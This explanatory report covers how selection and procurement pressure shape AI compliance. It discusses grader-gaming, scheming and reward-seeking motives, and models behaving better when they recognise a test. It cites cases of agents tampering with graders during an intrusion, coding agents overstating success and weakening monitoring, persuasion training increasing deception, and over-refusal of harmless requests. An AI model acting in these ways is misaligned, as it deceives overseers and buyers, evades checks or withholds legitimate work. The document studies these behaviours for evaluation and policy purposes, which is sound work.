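Retraining may not remove grader-following. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants receives full reward, so training has nothing to correct. If developers add training cases in which grader-following used to cause trouble, the model may just learn what the grader wants in those cases. For a buyer, such a model's true compliance depends on whether its ordinary work resembles graded work.

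There is some evidence of this beyond o3. According to *Why do models task game*, whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploits a loophole in a task depends partly on what it has been led to believe about oversight and the grader's ability. Brennan and colleagues also describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026, in which roughly 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that the agents aimed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The investigation also recorded cases of restraint, and it did not establish how the agents came to behave this way.

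Reinforcement learning may matter less in other model families. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining on a large body of text and from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The researchers had not expected this finding and caution against applying it to other models. If the finding holds for rule-following, an analyst estimating the transmission term for a new Gemini version should examine the example answers as well as the grader.

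### Which motives the process favours

The behavioural selection model is a theory that tries to explain such results in general terms. *Physics of RL* summarises it as the claim that patterns of thinking that correlate with high reward will become more common during reinforcement learning. In this theory, a "motive" is a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to a certain result. The term is used to predict behaviour and does not imply that an AI model has feelings or a single coherent goal.

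Three kinds of motive can earn the highest possible reward. Fitness-seekers pursue selection itself or something that directly causes it, such as reward. Schemers have some further goal that they can reach only if training preserves them, so they seek reward as a means to it. The third kind is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the user in conversation, which together earn full reward without any general aim. Models with any of these three kinds of motive can behave identically during training and differently afterwards. The motives that developers want can also earn full reward, but only if the grader never rewards anything else.

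Varied training may give general motives an advantage over narrow ones. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model in which an AI system can solve each task either by a method specific to that task or by reasoning about how to get reward. The system increasingly uses whichever approach earns more reward, and it gets better at an approach with practice. A method specific to spreadsheets improves only when the system works on spreadsheets, whereas reasoning about reward may improve with practice on any task. With enough different tasks, reasoning about reward comes to dominate even if it was rare at first, though more tasks are needed the rarer it was. *Physics of RL* describes several of the model's assumptions as unrealistic, including that skill in one approach never helps the other. A commenter noted that the model also leaves out the effort needed to learn a skill.

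The o3 results are consistent with the prediction that more varied training favours reasoning about reward. But they don't test it, because the researchers compared earlier and later versions from one run and didn't change how varied the training was.

If the prediction is right, buyers face a trade-off in how broad to make the test. A narrow test, like the insurer's 400 direct requests, encourages developers to train for that type of request. A much broader test prevents this, but developers who train on equally broad material may produce models that are better at working out what any test rewards.

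The theory's predictions change when the reward for scoring well is deployment. Developers test a system before they release it, and a router then gives more traffic to the models that score well. During testing, developers can credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that cares only about reward during training will accept, which gives them a reason not to release it. A system that seeks deployment will refuse, and so will a schemer that needs to be deployed. These tests should therefore favour systems with the intended motives and any others that imitate them well enough.

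In a pool of models, the display gap would therefore become concentrated in breaches that do not reduce a model's share. A system that seeks traffic would follow the rule wherever a tester or customer might notice a breach, but it might still give another person's address to a caller who was satisfied with the answer.

There is much less evidence for this part of the theory than for grader-following. Højmark and colleagues' test can't separate a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, because both adjust to what the grader rewards. The theory also allows for influences other than selection. Today's models still behave much as they learned to in pretraining, and many never discover the hacks that would earn more reward, so training can't reinforce those hacks. The order of training may matter as well, since a model penalised early for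 a hack may never try a subtler version. Mixtures of narrow motives, shaped largely by pretraining, are compatible with most of what researchers have observed so far.

### How later training wears away good conduct

A model that has learned to follow a rule may stop following it after further training for other purposes. Brennan and colleagues study this by modelling agents that choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In a process they call socialisation, one agent counts how often people have rewarded each choice in a given situation and gradually comes to make each choice about that often. They then place the agent in an environment that rewards only finished tasks, much as a developer might train a new version purely for capability.

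Every task-only case adds to the count in favour of breaking the rule. In an invented example, an agent has learned from 100 cases, and people rewarded good conduct in 90 of them, so it breaks the rule 10 percent of the time. After 20 task-only cases, it breaks the rule in 30 cases out of 120, or 25 percent of the time. After 80, it does so half the time. An agent that had learned the same balance from 1,000 cases would need 800 task-only cases to reach that rate. Longer socialisation thus protects the agent in proportion to its length, as Brennan and colleagues prove for their model. But breaches increase well before the agent breaks the rule most of the time, so a buyer who asks only whether a model usually complies will notice the decline late.

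Limited memory weakens this protection. If the agent remembers only the latest 100 cases, it will break the rule more than half the time after 45 task-only cases, whether it had seen 100 or 1,000 cases before them. Neural networks don't keep such explicit counts. In experiments with small networks, Brennan and colleagues found that both the training target and the retention of experience affect how well conduct survives, but they don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

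Giving conduct a fixed weight in the objective doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent gives any positive weight to the task, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. A hard prohibition avoids this because later training can't weaken it. The insurer could, for example, have separate software withhold a policyholder's details from the model until the caller passes the identity check. But experience can't correct a mistaken prohibition. If the check wrongly excluded a policyholder's legal representative, the model could not learn to make an exception.

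## Comparing the cost of complying with the cost of appearing to comply

A developer competing for traffic will tend to raise a model's score through true compliance or display, whichever costs less per point. Suppose the developer of D, the weakest of the four invented models, has $150,000 for retraining. A point of true compliance costs $30,000, because someone has to collect real conversations and correct the model's answers. A point of display costs $10,000, because test-like prompts are cheap to write. The developer can therefore buy either five points of true compliance or 15 points of display. If all four models start with equal traffic and the other three stay the same, D gets 21.7 percent of the traffic under the proportional rule if its developer buys true compliance, and 23.9 percent if it buys display.

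Let x be the cost of a point of true compliance and y the cost of a point of display. With fitness written as w = a·t + b·g, as before, true compliance is the better investment only if

a/x > b/y.

At the invented prices, this holds only if a point of display earns less than a third of the credit that a point of true compliance earns, but under the proportional rule they earn equal credit. Prices also change as a model improves. The first points of compliance may be cheap, as they were for D, whose developer could fix a single faulty identity check, and the last ones may be very expensive.

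### How strong a penalty should be

A buyer can also punish models that it judges to be breaking the rule, but Lo and Zhao show that harsher punishment does not always work better when evaluators make mistakes. In their model, an AI system that evaluators judge non-compliant loses a fraction π of its growth as a penalty, for instance because people limit its deployment or withhold computing power. Evaluators misjudge a system with probability ε. Every system belongs to one of four types, and its successors inherit the type.

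| Type | Behaviour | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Ignores the rule | 1 − (1 − ε)π |
| Compliant | Follows the rule, at cost c | (1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Display | Ignores the rule but looks compliant, at cost c_D | 1 − c_D |
| Escape | Spreads outside the channels that people control, at cost c_E | 1 − c_E |

The costs are fractions of a system's growth, and the table omits a growth factor that all four types share. The escape type matters here only because compliance must also compete with its cost.

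Compliant systems outgrow self-directed ones when (1 − c)(1 − επ) is greater than 1 − (1 − ε)π. Rearranging this gives a minimum penalty:

π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε).

The penalty for breaking the rules has to be larger than the cost of complying. The more mistakes evaluators make, the larger it has to be, because they let some rule-breakers off and penalise some compliant systems.

Compliant systems outgrow the display and escape types when (1 − c)(1 − επ) is greater than both 1 − c_D and 1 − c_E, which gives a maximum penalty:

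π < (the smaller of c_D and c_E, minus c) / (ε(1 − c)).

There is a maximum because evaluators sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake but, in this model, never penalise display or escape. Increasing the penalty therefore increases the expected loss from complying but does not affect the other two types.

Lo and Zhao give an example in which compliance costs 0.10, display costs 0.15, escape costs 0.20, and evaluators are wrong 10 percent of the time. Selection then favours compliance only if the penalty is between 0.123 and 0.556. They calculate the fitness of each type at three penalties.

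| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Winner | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

At a penalty of 0.9, a compliant system loses 10 percent of its growth by complying and another 9 percent of what remains to mistaken penalties. Together, these losses make it grow more slowly than a system that only appears to comply.

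Even inside the window, compliant systems pull ahead slowly. At a penalty of 0.3, they gain 2.7 percent on display systems in each round, so their numbers take about 26 rounds to double relative to display systems. The best penalty in this example is about 0.17, near the bottom of the window. Raising the penalty to that level holds back self-directed systems, which are the strongest rivals at lower penalties. Beyond it, display systems become the strongest rivals, and a higher penalty only hurts compliant systems.

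The advantage also lasts only as long as the penalty does. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, complying reduces growth by 5 percent, and people have stopped controlling AI systems and no longer favour compliant ones. After fifty AI generations, the ratio of fully compliant systems to self-directed ones falls to about 8 percent of its starting level.

### How the window depends on error rates and detection

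Lo and Zhao give figures for only one error rate. Putting other rates into their formulas, with the same costs, gives results that do not appear in their paper.

| Evaluators' error rate | Minimum penalty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | None |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 27% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 30% | No penalty works | No penalty works |

If the error rate is below about 5.6 percent, even the strongest penalty, excluding every system that fails, would favour compliance. Once the error rate reaches about 27 percent, no penalty does. A buyer therefore can't make up for a poor test by penalising failure more harshly, but with a good test hardly needs to worry about being too harsh.

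The maximum depends heavily on the assumption that display always escapes the penalty. If evaluators instead catch display systems with probability d, the fitness of display is (1 − c_D)(1 − dπ). With the original costs and a 10 percent error rate, compliance then beats display at every possible penalty if d is above about 4.7 percent. Catching one display system in twenty is therefore enough to remove the maximum, even though evaluators still wrongly penalise one compliant system in ten. This is because display already costs more than compliance in this example, so a modest risk of punishment is enough to make it lose.

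The assumption about costs matters more. In Lo and Zhao's figures, display costs 50 percent more than compliance, whereas D's developer could gain a point through display for a third of what a point of real compliance would cost. If display costs only 0.05, its fitness is 0.95, while the fitness of compliance can't exceed 0.90. No penalty then makes compliance win, and any penalty above about 0.06 favours display over openly ignoring the rule. Evaluators would have to catch at least 15 percent of display systems before even the harshest penalty favoured compliance. If they caught half, any penalty above about 0.13 would favour it.

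Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, partly because the quantities in their wider model are hard to estimate. For a buyer, the most useful things to estimate are whether appearing to comply costs less than complying and how often the buyer catches models that only appear to comply.

### When a signal separates good models from bad ones

The requirement that appearing to comply cost more than complying is an instance of a general condition from signalling theory. A signal separates two types when it costs less for the type the observer wants to identify. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea for job markets and returned to it in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* (2002). Employers can't directly see how able an applicant is, but they can infer it from education if education costs able people less than it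 costs others. Able applicants then get a degree, and the rest don't find it worthwhile.

For compliance, suppose that a buyer's belief that a model complies is worth V to its developer. Each unit of evidence costs p to the developer of a compliant model and q to the developer of a non-compliant one. Requiring n units separates them if

n·p < V < n·q.

In a hypothetical case, the contract is worth $1 million (V), and each unit of evidence costs a compliant developer $200,000 (p) and a developer that only appears to comply $500,000 (q). The buyer can tell them apart by requiring three or four units, because the compliant developer spends at most $800,000 and the other would have to spend at least $1.5 million. If each unit costs both developers $200,000, the buyer can't tell them apart by requiring more evidence of the same kind, which only makes the contract less profitable for both until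 both give up.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi independently proposed that animals signal their quality honestly through handicaps such as a peacock's tail. Grafen's *Biological signals as handicaps* proved that, under fairly general conditions, a stable signalling system exists when the handicap principle's requirements hold, and that any such system meets those requirements. Collins, in *Conspicuous consumption as a handicap*, explains that most earlier attempts to model the principle mathematically had failed because they left out the handicap's greater burden on low-quality males. Biologists still argue about whether honest signals have to be wasteful. For a buyer, a test's value depends on the difference between what developers who comply and developers who only appear to comply must spend on it, and its total cost is a poor guide to that value.

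The insurer's 400 prompts don't meet this condition, because cheap training on similar prompts put Birch ahead of Alder. On a random sample of ordinary conversations, Alder would do well without further work, while Birch's developer would first have to repair the model.

AI can weaken a signal by making it cheap to imitate. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) considers cases in which low-quality senders using AI can produce polished work at a lower cost than high-quality senders working by hand. Under the paper's assumptions, hard evidence is more efficient than polished work because it costs the high-quality sender less while costing an imitator the same. Both types may still send the same signal if a more distinctive one would cost the high-quality sender more than recognition is worth. A vendor's compliance manual seems to count as polished work, because a language model can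 write one whether or not the vendor follows it.

Buyers also bear the cost of checking compliance. Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, argue that analyses of animal signals had neglected the time, energy and risk involved for the receiver in assessing a signaller. If a full assessment demands a lot of these and adds little valuable information, the receiver does better to settle for a less reliable signal that is easier to assess. A buyer that pays for audits but bears only part of the harm from breaches is in a similar position.

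### Why a vendor stops at the procurement floor

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that sells an AI system, a buyer that deploys it, and a regulator that can fine the vendor only when it has evidence. The vendor moves first, choosing separately how open the system is to audit and how much to do to prevent harm, which they call mitigation. The buyer adopts the system if its openness meets the procurement floor, then decides how closely to monitor it. If harm then occurs, the chance that anyone can prove it rises with both openness and monitoring.

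The vendor is exactly as open as the floor requires, because it needs that much openness to win the contract, and any more costs money and makes fines more likely. The buyer monitors a little less when the system is more open, but not by enough to cancel the increase in evidence. This result assumes that buyers give no credit for openness above the floor. In the model, the buyer can even see how much mitigation the vendor has done but ignores it when deciding whether to buy.

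Mitigation depends on the fines that the vendor expects. In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, where they set most of the parameters to 1, the vendor chooses

mitigation = 1 − exp(−(F + M)) / (1 + M) + A,

up to a maximum of 0.6, at which no harm remains. Here F is the floor, M is the buyer's monitoring and A is the strength of independent audits. The division by 1 + M reflects an extra benefit to the vendor: a safer system gives the buyer less reason to monitor, so any remaining harm is less likely to lead to a fine.

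Lock-in weakens this incentive by discouraging monitoring. A buyer that has built its software around one vendor's system can't credibly threaten to leave or easily obtain compensation, so evidence of a failure is less useful to it. The buyer therefore monitors less, and the vendor, expecting fewer fines, mitigates less. Burnat and Davidson compare three settings. In each, harm would occur 60 percent of the time without mitigation, and the floor is 0.2.

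| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audits | Monitoring | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier switching and audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The vendor's openness stays at 0.2 in all three settings, so a buyer who checked only whether the vendor met the floor would see the same result whether harm occurred in 37 percent of cases or in none. The score can therefore stay the same while true compliance changes a great deal.

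In the third setting, which Burnat and Davidson call a combined reform, the audits account for the whole effect. Audits of strength 0.42 are enough to eliminate harm in this example whatever the switching cost, so audits of strength 1 would do so even with high lock-in. With no switching cost and no independent audits, the same equations still give a 21 percent chance of harm. Raising the floor from 0.2 to 0.5 while lock-in stays high would do slightly better, at 19 percent. This floor measures how easily outsiders can prove a failure, so asking vendors for more documents would raise it only if the documents helped with proof.

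In their general results, strong enough audit rights bring mitigation to the socially best level at any degree of lock-in, because the evidence doesn't depend on the vendor's cooperation or the buyer's monitoring. Portability, or the ease of moving to another vendor, works indirectly by making monitoring worthwhile. It helps most where harm is costly to the buyer and monitoring works well. Mandatory incident reports give the regulator another source of evidence, but they help only to the extent that they arrive in usable form and lead to sanctions.

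Liability for harm helps even when detection is weak, because in the model the vendor pays whenever harm occurs. Under real liability law, harm doesn't automatically lead to payment. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but a claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A policyholder whose address Birch disclosed might never find out where the leak came from.

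Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can become another form of display if vendors control its scope or if vendor and auditor both benefit from seeming rigorous. They chose the numbers for illustration rather than fitting them to data, so the example can't show how large an effect any remedy would have in practice. The model also has only one vendor, so it doesn't address whether competition between vendors would improve matters.

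### How competition can help users of imperfect models

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user can sometimes do almost as well with several misaligned models as with one that fully shares the user's aims. Its example is a doctor who consults medical AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system promotes good treatment for patients but also favours its sponsor's drugs. No single system is reliable, but their biases offset one another, so an average of their aims comes close to the doctor's own.

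The main assumption, which the researchers call market alignment, generalises this example. It requires some weighted average of the providers' preferences, with no negative weights, to match the user's preferences to within a small error, apart from a constant. They measure preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights can be unequal, and nobody needs to know them.

In the version closest to procurement, each provider commits to a model, and the user evaluates them all and picks the one that serves the user best. At equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own model, the user loses at most twice the matching error compared with having a perfectly aligned model.

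The proof is by contradiction. If the user were losing more than that, any provider could offer the perfectly aligned model and the user would choose it. Since no provider does, each must like the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one, and the same holds for any weighted average of their preferences. But one such average nearly matches the user's preferences, so the user can't be much worse off under the current outcome, which contradicts the assumption of a larger loss. The factor of two arises because the matching error enters once for each of the two outcomes. If the user consults all the models instead of choosing one, the guarantee needs further assumptions about how well an aligned model could inform the user.

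Collina and colleagues tested the market-alignment assumption by asking whether weighted combinations of models match a person's judgements better than any single model does. They made 100 variants of a language model by rewording its instructions. In a test on 1,000 ethical scenarios, the same model with a different set of instructions stood in for the person, and the best weighted combination had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single variant. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was more than 70 percent. Simple averaging did badly, and on films it was worse than the best single variant. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any one model did.

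These tests support the claim that a good combination often exists, but they don't show that real providers would compete as the theorem requires. The researchers also simulated markets of up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases adding a second provider helped considerably. The researchers acknowledge that real providers may not reach an equilibrium and that the theory assumes users evaluate and use the models correctly.

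The theorem also assumes all users have the same preferences. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends it to many users and providers. If providers can commit to different behaviour for different users, a market-alignment condition similar to the original one is enough for every user to get the benefits of a fully aligned model. If they must offer everyone the same model, the guarantee needs a stronger condition and further assumptions.

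### What happens when models train to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by training models to win approval. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personal backgrounds, then chose between them.

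The researchers then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories against the source material. The table shows results for text feedback, with win rates against the untrained model.

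| Model and task | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of the two models and five measures. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often after training but spread less disinformation. In one sales example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of, while the model trained with text feedback called it "soft and flexible silicone", a detail that wasn't in the product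 description.

The percentages in the paper's abstract make the effects look larger and neater than they are. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. The abstract pairs that rise with a 6.3 percent increase in sales, but the sales increase came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent. The largest effect, an increase in Qwen's false social media posts from about 17 to 49, is much more convincing. But the reported variation comes from running the checker three times, so it doesn't show how much the results would differ if the researchers trained the models again.

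El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The models again became more persuasive, and on average misrepresentation in sales increased by 18 percent and populist rhetoric by 19 percent. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They conclude that the effect depends on both the audience and the kind of misconduct.

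In a test of one sales model, real people preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. That closely matches the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness seems real. The test didn't measure whether people noticed or minded false claims.

### Why one study finds a benefit and the other a harm

The two studies make different assumptions about what the chooser knows. Collina and colleagues' user picks the model that will actually serve the user best, whereas El and Zou's audience sees only the messages and can't check them against the product or the news story. Collina and colleagues' proof fails if the user can't tell which model is better, because a provider that offered a better model might not win the user, just as Alder lost the insurer's traffic to Birch. El and Zou suggest that real customers might reduce the problem by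 using outside knowledge to penalise false claims.

Drug companies want doctors to prescribe different drugs, so their biases can cancel out, but every seller in El and Zou's experiment benefits from exaggeration. A weighted average can't remove a bias that all providers share. Suppose every provider values the most expensive option 0.20 more than the user does and the other options exactly as the user does. The best match is then off by 0.10, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.20, as large as the bias. Developers probably share a bias towards spending less on compliance, since it saves them all money.

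El and Zou's experiment also provides less evidence about competition than its title suggests. During training, both messages came from the same model, and no rival firm responded to its success. A monopolist that trained its model on customers' approval would face the same pressure to exaggerate. The experiment is better evidence about retraining on a flawed score, which changes models through the transmission term, than about choice among competing developers.

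Adding competitors can help or hurt buyers, depending on whether they can tell how well each model really serves them. If they can, a larger and more varied market makes it more likely that some combination of providers' interests matches theirs. If they see only a score, each extra model is another chance for one with a large display gap to rank first.

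## Checking whether a score is rewarding appearance

Buyers who want to benefit from competition have to find out how well each model follows the rule in ordinary use. They can measure compliance with the same rule twice, in the announced test that produces the score and in a live audit. The difference estimates each model's display gap, and buyers can then check traffic records to see whether models with larger gaps are gaining share. Developers have a similar problem with their own tests. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

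### Measuring one rule in two settings

The analyst first has to word the rule precisely enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether the model broke it. For instance, the insurer must decide whether confirming an address the caller has already given counts as disclosing it. The same graders should then mark both sets of answers, mixed together so they can't easily tell which set an answer came from.

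Grading errors are most harmful when they differ between the two settings. Suppose a grader catches every breach in the test's short exchanges but misses 30 percent of breaches in long conversations. Birch breaks the rule in 20 percent of live cases but would appear to break it in 14 percent, so its display gap would seem to be 9 points instead of 15. People should therefore check a random sample of the answers the grader passed.

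The models also have to do comparable live work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used AI judges to examine 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In a public collection, agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8 percent of sessions and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 percent. In Transluce's own traffic, the figures were 0.1 and 0.0 percent. Zhang warns against comparing individual models, because each handled a different, non-random part of the data. A buyer with a router can avoid this problem by sending each model a small random sample of requests, whatever its score, and auditing its work on them.

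### How many cases to check

If a model follows the rule at rate p₁ on the test and p₂ in use, the number of cases needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Detecting a gap between 95 percent on a test and 90 percent in use takes about 430 cases in each condition. Birch's gap, between 95 and 80 percent, would take only about 70, while Alder's, between 94 and 92 percent, would take about 2,550. An audit with 430 cases in each condition would miss Alder's gap about four times in five, so finding no significant difference doesn't prove that a model has no gap.

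Only cases where the rule applies count towards these totals. If the rule applies to one request in fifty, the analyst must search about 21,500 requests to find 430 cases. Cases from the same conversation add less information than cases from different ones. With ten cases per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the audit needs 1.9 times as many cases, or about 820.

Even an audit that detects a gap measures it only roughly. With 430 cases in each condition, a measured gap of five points has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

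### Whether models with large gaps are gaining share

The analyst next multiplies each model's change in share by its display gap and adds the products, then does the same with true compliance. The two totals are the selection terms of the Price equation, so the variance and covariance conditions for each to be positive also apply. The worrying result is a positive total for the gap and a negative one for true compliance.

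A buyer who runs the router can separate the effect of the score from the effects of price and capability by calculating what each model's share would have been if the score alone had set it.

Audit errors carry over into these results. The table gives the covariance of fitness and true compliance in the invented pool, with the 95 percent margin of error from auditing 430 cases per model.

| Rounds completed | Covariance of fitness and true compliance | Margin of error |
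|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.0063 | ±0.0021 |
| 7 | −0.0001 | ±0.0011 |
| 22 | −0.0019 | ±0.0006 |

The audit would clearly show that the rule favours true compliance at the start and works against it after 22 rounds. The effect changes direction around the seventh round, and no affordable audit could show which direction it has at that point.

Having few models adds another kind of uncertainty. If the four models are the whole pool, their covariance describes what happened to that pool, apart from measurement error. But a buyer usually wants to know how the rule will treat models that developers haven't released yet, and four models are a very small sample for that. Leaving D out of the starting pool changes the covariance from +0.0063 to −0.0017, which reverses the conclusion. The correlation between true compliance and display gap in the pool is about −0.6, but the standard 95 percent interval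 for a sample of four runs from −0.99 to +0.85.

Luck on the test can also mislead the analyst. A lucky result raises a model's score, and therefore its share, and it raises the model's estimated gap by as much as the score. Lucky models will then make the rule seem to favour display. To find out whether a gap will last, the analyst should estimate it from test results the router has never used.

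### Separating three causes of a gap

A display gap can come from chance, from a difference between the test cases and ordinary cases, or from a model behaving differently when someone tests it. Two extra measurements help to separate these causes. One is a retest on fresh prompts of the original kind, on which the model follows the rule at rate m′. The other is an announced test made from recordings of ordinary cases, on which its rate is u. The gap is then

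m − t = (m − m′) + (m′ − u) + (u − t).

The table applies this to Birch, with invented results for the two extra tests.

| Cause | Comparison | Sign | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Score minus retest | Zero on average, but usually positive for a model chosen for its high score | 95 − 94 = 1 |
| Shift between test and use | Retest minus announced test on ordinary cases | Positive if the test is easier than the work, negative if it is harder | 94 − 83 = 11 |
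| Behaviour that depends on being tested | Announced test on ordinary cases minus live audit | Positive if the model behaves better when tested, negative if it behaves worse | 83 − 80 = 3 |

Most of Birch's gap here comes from the narrow test. Adding more prompts of the same kind would reduce the effect of chance but not the other 14 points of the gap. The 3 points in the last row are less certain, because distinguishing 83 percent from 80 takes about 2,600 cases in each condition. Replaying a recorded conversation is also an imperfect substitute for a live one, because the customer's later messages were replies to another model.

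### How much hindsight flatters a model

A model's past results overstate its future compliance if it was lucky or if the next requests are of a different kind. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measured both effects using published results for 44 models on 393 requests in seven categories. An answer counted as harmful if either of two AI judges rated it harmful.

The researchers set some categories aside, chose the model with the lowest rate of harm on the others, and measured its harm on the set-aside categories. A company deploying a model could choose this way, because the method uses only past results. The researchers compared this choice with one made in hindsight, the model that did best on the set-aside requests. For the smaller pools, they averaged over 200 random selections of models.

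| Models in the pool | Harm from the hindsight choice | Harm from the choice a deployer could make | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.187 | 0.230 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| 44 | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.113 |

With all 44 models to choose from, the model chosen in hindsight gave no harmful answers, while the one a deployer could have chosen gave them in 11.3 percent of cases. The model chosen in hindsight could differ each time the researchers set aside a new group of categories. Across all 393 requests, the best single model gave harmful answers 3.3 percent of the time.

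When Bhatti and Vaddina set aside requests at random instead of by category, the difference was only 0.003 with two models and 0.030 with 44. Random splits keep the old and new requests similar, so chance explains most of this difference. The difference was much larger when they set aside whole categories, which suggests that the change in the kind of request matters more than chance. They caution that subtracting one difference from the other wouldn't give the exact effect of that change.

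The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. With 44 models and whole categories set aside, the difference shrinks from 0.113 to 0.012 when a GPT model is the only judge of what is harmful. With two models, it is 0.029 under that judge and 0.043 under the other, a Llama model, compared with 0.002 under either judge for random splits. One category, copyright, accounts for much of the contrast between the two kinds of split. Only three of the seven collections of safety results that Bhatti and Vaddina tested met the statistical criterion they had set in advance. All the requests came from benchmarks, so the study shows how well results carry over to new kinds of test request. Results in ordinary use could differ by more or less.

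The researchers also trained routers to predict from the text of a request which model would do least harm. When whole categories were held out of training, in 82 to 91 percent of the combinations of pool and test set the router sent every request to the model a deployer would have picked from past results. With random splits, it used several models more often and on average did better than even the hindsight choice. A buyer may therefore think that a router is matching each request to a suitable model when, on unfamiliar work, it is sending every request to the top scorer.

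The safest model of the 44 also refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A score based only on harmful answers does not penalise these refusals. At the insurer, a model that refused to discuss any policy with anyone would never disclose an address. Auditors should therefore include harmless requests and count how many the model refuses.

### Whether models can recognise a test

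A model can behave differently when tested only if it can detect some difference between the test and ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) traces the first reports of evaluation awareness to Claude 3 Opus in 2024. During a task, the model wrote that someone might have inserted a piece of text as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They showed leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks.

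Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is now several releases old, so current models may well do better.

The same study found two sources of bias in earlier measurements. About 11 percent of the variation in ratings of real-use transcripts depended on which model had written them, because all the models judged Claude's transcripts to be more like real use. Question wording also introduced bias, because a question that brings out one model's ability can leave another doing little better than guessing. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The study's software is public, so a buyer whose test runs on Inspect, a common testing framework,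 can use it to check how easily models recognise the test.

Small models may be recognising only the layout of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) examined models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. In the smaller ones, the signal of test recognition depended on a few words or symbols in the prompt. Models close to 12 billion parameters showed more reasoning about the situation and more memory of known benchmarks. A tester can remove layout cues by changing the format.

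Asking a model whether it is seeing a test may make it suspect one, so some researchers look at its internal activity instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. It also notes that published reports use different measures, which makes their figures hard to compare.

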